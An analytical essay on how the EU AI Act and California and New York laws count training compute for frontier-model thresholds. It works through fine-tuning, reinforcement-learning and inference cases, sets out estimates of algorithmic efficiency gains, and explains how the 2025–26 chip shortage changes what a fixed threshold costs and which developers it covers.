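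A developer can also make several versions from one base model. Suppose it pre-trains the base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 8 × 10^24 to specialise one copy in programming and another 8 × 10^24 to specialise a second copy in mathematics. Under the state laws, each copy seems to have its own total of 9.8 × 10^25, because the training for one wasn't applied to the other, so neither would be a frontier model. If the two copies counted as one model, as in the European approach, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26.

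The state laws instead require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial and explain them in their safety frameworks.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in principle owe the same duties as the original provider. The Commission wants this to happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the one-third rule applies only to these downstream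 companies, not to the original provider.

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated by the architecture method, so the limit for modifying it would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute would take roughly 760,000 chip-hours on the H100-class chips from the earlier example at 40% utilisation, or about a month on a thousand chips.

The rule is easier to apply in tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights takes the same six operations per parameter per token as pre-training, so the number of parameters cancels out and the limit is a third of the original training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 4.9 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens would use 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the original training compute. If it froze nearly all the weights, it would need only about four operations per parameter per token and could use 7.4 trillion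 tokens before reaching the limit.

The Commission chose a relative limit because a fixed number of operations would catch quite small changes to very large models, while allowing a company to retrain a small model almost completely without reaching it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third limit today and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

The limit can be much lower if the original provider does not disclose its training compute. If the modifying company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek-V3's training compute were undisclosed and impossible to estimate, the limit for modifying it would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a company would reach after training on about 150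 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion.

A company that exceeds the limit when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the company must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of safety duties.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. But the second company used only 22% of the original amount, so it doesn't become a provider under the one-third test, and the first company's own total is still below the threshold. The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the Commission can add individual models to the systemic-risk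 category.

California and New York have no equivalent of the one-third rule. Their definition of a frontier model includes the compute of the original run, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model may well be a frontier model too. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model will almost never have used enough compute itself to be one. California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would eventually have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using more compute than a threshold set by a new state body.

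### A reinforcement-learning run in numbers

Reinforcement learning is harder to count than pre-training because much of the computation is spent generating text. The model generates several answers to each practice problem, and a program or another model scores them. As before, generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then runs reinforcement learning on 10 million problems. The model writes 50 answers to each problem, averaging 10,000 tokens per answer, and the developer trains on the best 10.

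| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Writing all the answers | 2 × 100 billion parameters × 5 trillion tokens | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training on the best answers | 6 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | | 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP |

The total is just above the European threshold. Without the computation used to write answers during reinforcement learning, it would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The guidelines don't specifically mention this computation, but the general rule clearly covers it, and so does the rule on discarded samples if the answers are private synthetic data. The provider would therefore have to notify the Commission and report its total to two significant figures, as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

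Scoring the answers may add more compute. The Commission exempts the compute for training a reward model, which learns to score answers, but doesn't mention the compute for running one. If a reward model of the same size read every answer once, it would perform another 10^24 operations, which should probably count under the general rule. Checking a mathematical answer against a known solution takes almost no compute.

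Writing answers takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the operations, because the model produces one token after another and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 10% utilisation during writing and 40% during training. Writing the answers would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and training on them about 420,000. A developer that applied the 40% figure to all 3.2 million chip-hours would get 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the reinforcement-learning stage, nearly three times the true figure of 1.6 × 10^24. The developer therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for each kind of work.

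The share of operations spent writing answers depends on how many of those answers the developer trains on. Here, writing accounts for more than 60% of the operations in the reinforcement-learning stage. If the developer trained on all 50 answers, writing would account for a quarter of the operations, but the whole stage would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Why use falls outside the count

A finished model answering a customer's question uses the same kind of computation as a model writing practice answers. The European rule counts the practice answers but not the reply to the customer, because its recital covers only computation done before deployment. The state laws cover training and modifications, so they don't count the reply either, since it doesn't change the model's weights.

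Counting the compute that customers use would also be impractical, because a developer can't estimate it before release. The total would reflect a model's popularity more than its danger. A model of DeepSeek-V3's design needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to write a token, a third of what it needed to train on one. After it had written about 44 trillion tokens, three times the size of its training data, its replies would have used as much compute as its pre-training. A widely used chatbot could write more than that without becoming any more capable.

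Ignoring inference compute is harder to justify when the compute is used to improve each answer. A model can reason at length before replying, or write many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the system uses more compute at inference. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a developer could have a highly capable system well below a threshold, whether or not it was trying to avoid one.

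### How far compute has moved

Developers have published little about how they divide their compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, as developers relied more on synthetic data, longer reasoning during use and methods in which models learn from their own output. They named OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the companies with models specialised in reasoning, and found that only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute allocation. Much of their guidance therefore relies on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

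DeepSeek-V3 used a small share of its chip-hours after pre-training, which is a useful baseline, but the model dates from the end of 2024, before most of the shift away from pre-training. Ansari (2026) argues that extra compute during use is sometimes comparable to a small training run, and that the claim that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false" at the frontier. The paper supports this mainly by describing mechanisms and citing other research, and does not measure how any developer splits its compute. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is still uncertain.

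The shift has already changed expert advice about what to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, unless there is a clear reason for an exception. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

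The effect of moving compute out of pre-training depends on where it goes. Suppose a developer that would have spent 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on pre-training moves 5 × 10^25 of it to reinforcement learning. Its total stays the same under the European and state rules, but a count of pre-training alone would fall to 7 × 10^25. If the developer instead spends that 5 × 10^25 on longer reasoning when customers use the model, its total falls to 7 × 10^25 under every rule, and the model is no longer a frontier model in California or New York.

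## What a compute figure says about capability

Even an exact count of training compute is useful to a regulator only as far as it indicates capability. It is a good indicator among models built at about the same time with similar methods, and a weaker one among models built years apart.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Researchers find one by training models of the same design with more and more compute and plotting the results. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a similar curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model scoring 50% would score about 69% with ten times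 the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

The same pattern appears in longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that each doubling of compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor.

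How much of a model's performance compute explains depends on which models are compared. Among the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after they adjusted for compute, release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, about four times the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. A compute threshold can therefore separate the very largest models from small ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two models near the threshold is more capable.

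### The same count buys more each year

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when developers find better model designs and training methods or use cleaner data, and a shortage of chips may push them to find savings faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way of combining the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

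Capability depends on effective compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can match an older model using that model's compute divided by g^t.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest measured rate at which the compute needed to match a given model falls. It pools four earlier estimates and puts the rate at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That compounds to about 16 times over three years, so a developer in 2026 would need about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. On a thousand of the H100-class chips from the earlier examples, the training run would take 18 days instead of 289.

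The American threshold also now corresponds to a more capable model than when it was set. When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in 2023, no developer had officially reported a model that large. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, matching a 10^26 model from 2023 now takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about two and a half years.

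Tadepalli gives the most weight to an estimate of the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. It is based on the falling prices of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware. A threshold on training compute needs a training rate. Two of the other three estimates measure training, and give 2.7 times a year for language models and 2.5 for image recognition, so the pooled rate is a reasonable substitute. The remaining estimate is only 1.1 times a year.

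### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates are much higher. Mertens and colleagues found that a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023, or roughly 3.5 times less each year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a 6-fold reduction each year, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research institute MIRI.

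| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Tadepalli's four | 1.1 times | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 times | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 × 10^22 FLOP |
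| MIRI | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

One H100 could perform the operations in the last row in about 32 hours. The 60-fold rate almost certainly didn't hold for three years, even if it was accurate over a few months.

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Researchers often estimate the rate by choosing a level of capability and fitting a line to the few models that reached it with less and less compute. Many of those compute figures are estimates, and a few unusual models can change the slope enormously. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that treating this pair as a trend would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

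Distillation also raises the measured rate. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not its parent model, so the parent's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This is a measurement error for someone studying algorithms, but the faster rates matter more to a regulator because the European and state rules also leave out the parent's training compute. Distillation only helps a developer catch up with a model that already exists, though, so it can't explain a new advance at the frontier.

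The lowest estimate in the table comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which showed that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help mainly at scale. Improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years.

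If this is right, the simple multiplication overstates what a developer can do with a small run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. Compute thresholds would then last longer, because small runs would stay weak. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, with results extrapolated to 10^23, and they didn't test the effects of better data or post-training. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found also came after both big changes. It therefore seems fair to use a working assumption of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for models trained without distillation, and to assume faster catch-up for developers who can distil.

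### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

The best-known case against compute thresholds, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), predates most of these measurements. Hooker, a computer scientist, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

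On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose in two years from an average of about 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. These comparisons are limited because they are based on model size, not compute. By the architecture method, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as training a 180-billion-parameter one if the smaller model trains on about 22 times as many tokens. The leaderboard shows that small models improved quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from longer training.

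Hooker's stronger argument is that a regulator can't justify a particular number without knowing which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of forecasting this. None of the policies Hooker reviewed explained why it used 10^25 or 10^26 instead of another figure. A compute figure also doesn't show which of two models of the same size has had safety training.

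Heim and Koessler accept much of this, so they would use compute only as a first filter. They disagree with Hooker about whether a crude filter is still worth having. Their filter would trigger only inexpensive, reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Other laws already use similar filters. American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they do a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess systemic risks.

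Two other papers support a limited role for compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has very little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

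The first-filter argument addresses only the mistake of catching a harmless model, whose developer can test it, find little danger and ask for lighter treatment. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the law doesn't require anyone to test it. The European Commission can still add such a model to the systemic-risk category if it hears about it, but the American states have no equivalent power. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how many strong models are below the threshold.

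### Strong models below the line

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case, with pre-training compute of 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then used it as the base for R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. R1 is unlikely to have crossed the European threshold, because the added training would have had to use more compute than all of V3's pre-training. Distillation from other companies' models may have helped R1's performance, but the compute used to train those models would not count toward its total under the law.

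OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the European threshold. Although gpt-oss-20b is well behind the frontier, it shows that efficiency gains reach small training runs.

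Nearer the frontier, compute figures are too uncertain to show which side of a threshold many models fall on. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If Grok 4 took less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the fivefold difference between it and GPT-5 would put GPT-5 below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that post-training would be unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 doesn't refute that, but it shows that a newer and better model can use less training compute than its predecessor.

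The evidence for 2026 is thinner because there seem to be no reliable public figures for the compute used to train the leading models. In September, Epoch AI's capability index scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the leading models are probably covered by the thresholds. It is less clear whether the cheaper models just behind them are covered, and outside estimates of compute are too rough to settle the question.

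A capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and some models are dangerous despite having little general capability. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biology tools take about a hundredth as much compute as general models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists specialised, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the basic limits of governing AI through compute. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he similarly argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Cravath reports that Anthropic, which supported SB 53, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models.

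The harm from missing a model depends on what the law does. Under a transparency law, the public goes without a report. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, where missing a model could be catastrophic. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves 3- to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, no limit would work.

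### Unremarkable models above the line

A model's compute total never falls, so a frontier model that exceeds the threshold stays above it even after its capabilities have become ordinary. In July 2024, Inflection-2, a chatbot model from the American company Inflection AI, was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, developers can now match a model of that size and date with about a sixteenth of the compute.

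Some models exceed a compute threshold without being especially risky. Hooker points out that xTrimoPGLM, a model trained on protein sequences, used six times as much compute as the Biden order's lower threshold for biological models without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier models. An inefficient general model can also exceed a threshold without being especially risky. The number of such cases will grow as more companies can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

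Lowering a threshold would cover more of the efficient, capable models but also more of the ordinary ones, and raising it would cover fewer of both. Which error is worse, missing capable models or including ordinary ones, depends on whether a law classifies models by how they compare with other models or by their absolute danger. The AI Act compares them with other models, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Those models have improved faster than models trained with a fixed amount of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together raise the effective compute of the largest models about tenfold a year. Models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP benefit only from the better algorithms, so each year's are more capable than the last but further behind the leaders.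 The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore covers more and more models that don't meet its definition of high-impact capabilities.

California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, and the risk from a model doesn't fall when a competitor builds a stronger one. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might need to legislate again. The American threshold misses more of the models that pose such a risk each year, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of danger.

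## How chip supply changes what a fixed threshold means

Better training methods increase what a developer can achieve with 10^26 operations. The chip market affects what those operations cost, how long they take and who can afford them. A law with a fixed threshold can therefore cover different developers from one year to the next, even if no one amends it.

The effective threshold is what a fixed number of operations amounts to in practice. The term can mean four things, and a chip shortage affects each one differently.

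| Reading | Meaning for a threshold of 10^26 | Effect of a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What it costs to perform 10^26 operations | The cost rises with the price of a chip-hour |
| Time and chips | How many chips the run needs, and for how long | A developer with fewer chips needs more time |
| Capability | How strong a model 10^26 operations can produce | No direct effect |
| Coverage | How many models or developers exceed 10^26 | The number falls if some developers plan smaller runs |

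A chip shortage does not directly change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because an operation contributes the same to a model whether the chip costs $2 an hour or $4. A shortage can change this indirectly if it pushes developers to find more efficient methods.

### One training run at different prices

The earlier example of a run at the American threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, which costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and $280 million at $4. Both hourly rates are close to real prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for mid-October, from an index of actual rentals, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock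 Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

The table shows what happens to the run when the price, the number of chips or their speed changes.

| Scenario | Chip-hours | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at $2 an hour | 70 million | $140 million | 145 days |
| The price doubles to $4 | 70 million | $280 million | 145 days |
| The price stays at $2, but only 10,000 chips are available | 70 million | $140 million | 289 days |
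| 10,000 chips at $4 | 70 million | $280 million | 289 days |
| 20,000 chips that are twice as fast, at $2 | 35 million | $70 million | 72 days |
| 10,000 chips that are twice as fast, at $4 | 35 million | $140 million | 145 days |

The last row has the same cost and duration as the first, because doubling the chips' speed cancels out a shortage that doubles the price and halves the number of chips. All six runs perform 10^26 operations, so they count the same under the law. If the developer used the same data and methods each time, the six models would also be about equally capable.

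Prices can still change which developers the law covers, because developers have budgets. Suppose a developer can spend $150 million on chips for one run. At $2 per chip-hour, it can perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer in California. At $4, it can perform only 5.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If chips then become twice as fast at the same $4, the developer is above the threshold again. A deadline can also keep a developer below the threshold. With 10,000 of the original chips and 180 days, it can perform only 6.2 × 10^25 operations, however much money it has.

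All of these totals are far above the European threshold, which costs $14 million to $28 million to reach at these prices. Doubling the price matters much less there, because a company that can afford a $14 million training run can often afford a $28 million one.

When the thresholds were new, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a 10^26 run would cost about $69 million on H100s at $2 an hour. That is half the figure above because he assumed 8-bit instead of 16-bit training. On the older A100, with 16-bit training and a price of $0.80 an hour, he estimated that the same number of operations would cost about $119 million. He then added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which raised the H100 estimates to $104 million for the American threshold and $10.4 million for the European one. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies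 than it expected.

Faster chips cost more to rent. Asianet Newsable reports that Nebius's new price for the B200, the H100's successor, is $8.50 an hour, about 1.9 times the hourly price of an H100. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so at peak speed each operation costs about a sixth less than on an H100.

### Who controls the supply

The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips used outside China but don't manufacture them. They rely on a few suppliers for three main components, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks separately.

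The logic die does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes these dies on silicon wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model's parameters and quickly feeds them to the logic die. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it.

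In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring so that data can move between them quickly. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, and TSMC makes the logic die about eight weeks before that. Extra orders therefore take at least four months to fill, even when every factory has spare capacity.

Large cloud and technology companies buy many of the finished chips. Many other developers rent AI chips from these companies or from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting them out.

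Governments have power over parts of this chain. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, Taiwan can regulate TSMC, and South Korea can regulate its memory makers. The United States has the widest reach because its export rules determine which foreign buyers may have the best chips.

### What Europe and California can influence

ASML gives the EU only a little influence over the chip supply chain. The Dutch government, not the European Commission, decides on ASML's export licences, and blocking exports would reduce the world's supply of chips without getting Europe any more of them. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 subsidises chip factories in Europe, but these take years to build and mostly won't make AI chips. The factory that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden, for example, will use older manufacturing processes than AI chips need. The EU can do more to give European companies access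 to compute. It already helps pay for public supercomputers that they can use, which lowers their compute costs without changing the world price.

California is home to Nvidia, AMD and Google, but their chips are made elsewhere and the federal government controls exports. The state can speed up or slow down data centre construction through its planning and electricity rules, but a developer can train its model in Texas and still have to comply with SB 53. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public research computing cluster that would help Californian universities but is unlikely to affect the market.

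Both governments control their own laws, including the threshold, the rules for counting operations and any additional tests, such as California's revenue test. They can change these when chip supply changes, but they have little control over the supply itself.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The latest shortage began with packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. According to Epoch AI, that capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

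Memory then became the main constraint. The designers' new chips used much more of it, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 on the H200. By the second half of 2025, the designers were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by the end of the year memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. Epoch AI reports that some customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

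Memory makers can't expand as fast as TSMC expanded its packaging lines. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. HBM also uses the same wafers as ordinary memory, so the shortage has spread to other computer parts. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites a JP Morgan forecast that ordinary memory will cost 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits from high prices, so its forecast isn't neutral, but its customers' commitments support it.

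Higher memory prices soon helped raise the cost of renting AI chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, reports that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some cloud operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters. Demand was also rising sharply, mainly from AI agents and image and video generation. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then almost no H100s were available to rent on any terms, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

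The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 increases the cost of the 10^26-operation run from $119 million to $165 million. A developer with $150 million could have performed 1.27 × 10^26 operations at the October price but only about 9.2 × 10^25 at the March price. SB 53 became law in September 2025, when chips were close to their cheapest. Six months later, this developer could no longer have afforded a run large enough for the law to cover.

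SemiAnalysis also arranges chip rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but other sources show a similar rise over the year. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, cites a later SemiAnalysis figure that the one-year contract price rose 60% over twelve months. A 60% rise from $1.70 would be $2.72, very close to the price in the October index.

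Data from another firm, Ornn, shows a less steady rise. According to the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, just when SemiAnalysis saw contract prices jump, and started to recover in April and May. By late October the H100 was up 54% on January and the H200 up 143%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the same firm, gives 35% and 160%. Ornn and SemiAnalysis may be tracking different markets. SemiAnalysis says that many price indices use short-term or advertised prices, while most renting is on contracts of six months or more. The cost of 10^26 operations depends heavily on how a developer rents its chips.

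Contract terms can matter more than the hourly price. Hindustan Times reports that cloud providers now often require contracts lasting several years, with as much as 30% of the cost paid in advance. If a developer rented 20,000 H100s for two years at $2.35 an hour, the contract would cost about $820 million. A 30% advance would be about $250 million, which is more than the $165 million cost of the 145-day run. A large AI company can use the chips for other work during the rest of the contract, but a start-up that only wanted to train one large model would need far more money than the run itself costs.

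The world's supply of AI computing power kept growing throughout the shortage, but prices rose because demand grew faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after an even faster rise in 2023. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people wanted was growing about 10-fold. Epoch AI calls the demand estimate highly uncertain. But if these estimates are roughly right, training runs now compete for chips with customers' use of finished models, which doesn't count towards any threshold.

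### What the shortage did to training runs

The clearest evidence that the shortage stopped a training run concerns a small one. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for a two-month run and couldn't find a suitable contract. If the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.5% of the European systemic-risk threshold. Y Combinator later set up a cluster for its own start-ups.

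Indian companies have had similar trouble. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) reports that companies wait three to four months for chips even when they have enough money, and that some suppliers want three-year commitments. For these companies the shortage mainly means delay, which a price index doesn't measure.

Large companies have had to ration chips internally. Google moved compute from a team led by Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher, to another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. According to people familiar with the matter, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. These reports show that the shortage limited research at one of the richest AI companies, but not that it made Google's largest training runs smaller.

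The best-documented delays to frontier training in 2026 were not caused by chip shortages. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A lack of chips may also have delayed or reduced some frontier runs without this becoming public, since companies rarely explain how they plan their training. The strongest forecast of chip-related delays concerns export controls. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to double to a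 year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026).

### The argument from outside supply

These facts suggest an argument against compute thresholds:

1. The governments that set compute thresholds don't control the supply of chips.
2. The supply of chips decides which developers can reach a fixed number of operations.
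3. Therefore, whoever controls the supply decides which developers the law covers.
4. Therefore, a compute threshold is not a robust basis for regulation.

The first premise is true of the EU and the American states. It would be only partly true of the US federal government if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. Federal export rules strongly affect foreign developers, but American developers also depend on TSMC and the memory makers, which no American regulator can order to produce more.

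However, many laws have thresholds based on quantities that regulators don't control. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, has a threshold based on how many people use a platform. Lack of control is a problem only if the quantity changes for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose.

The second premise is much weaker for large developers than for small ones, partly because chips last for years. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and would normally have 25 million a year later, in line with the recent growth in sales. If chip makers delivered only half of the 15 million new chips, the world would have 17.5 million, which is 30% less than expected but still 75% more than the year before. The largest sites are also far bigger than a 10^26 run requires. Epoch AI lists a site with the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, which could complete the 70 million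 chip-hours in about ten days. A company with access to a site like that could still train a model above the threshold if it lost half its chips.

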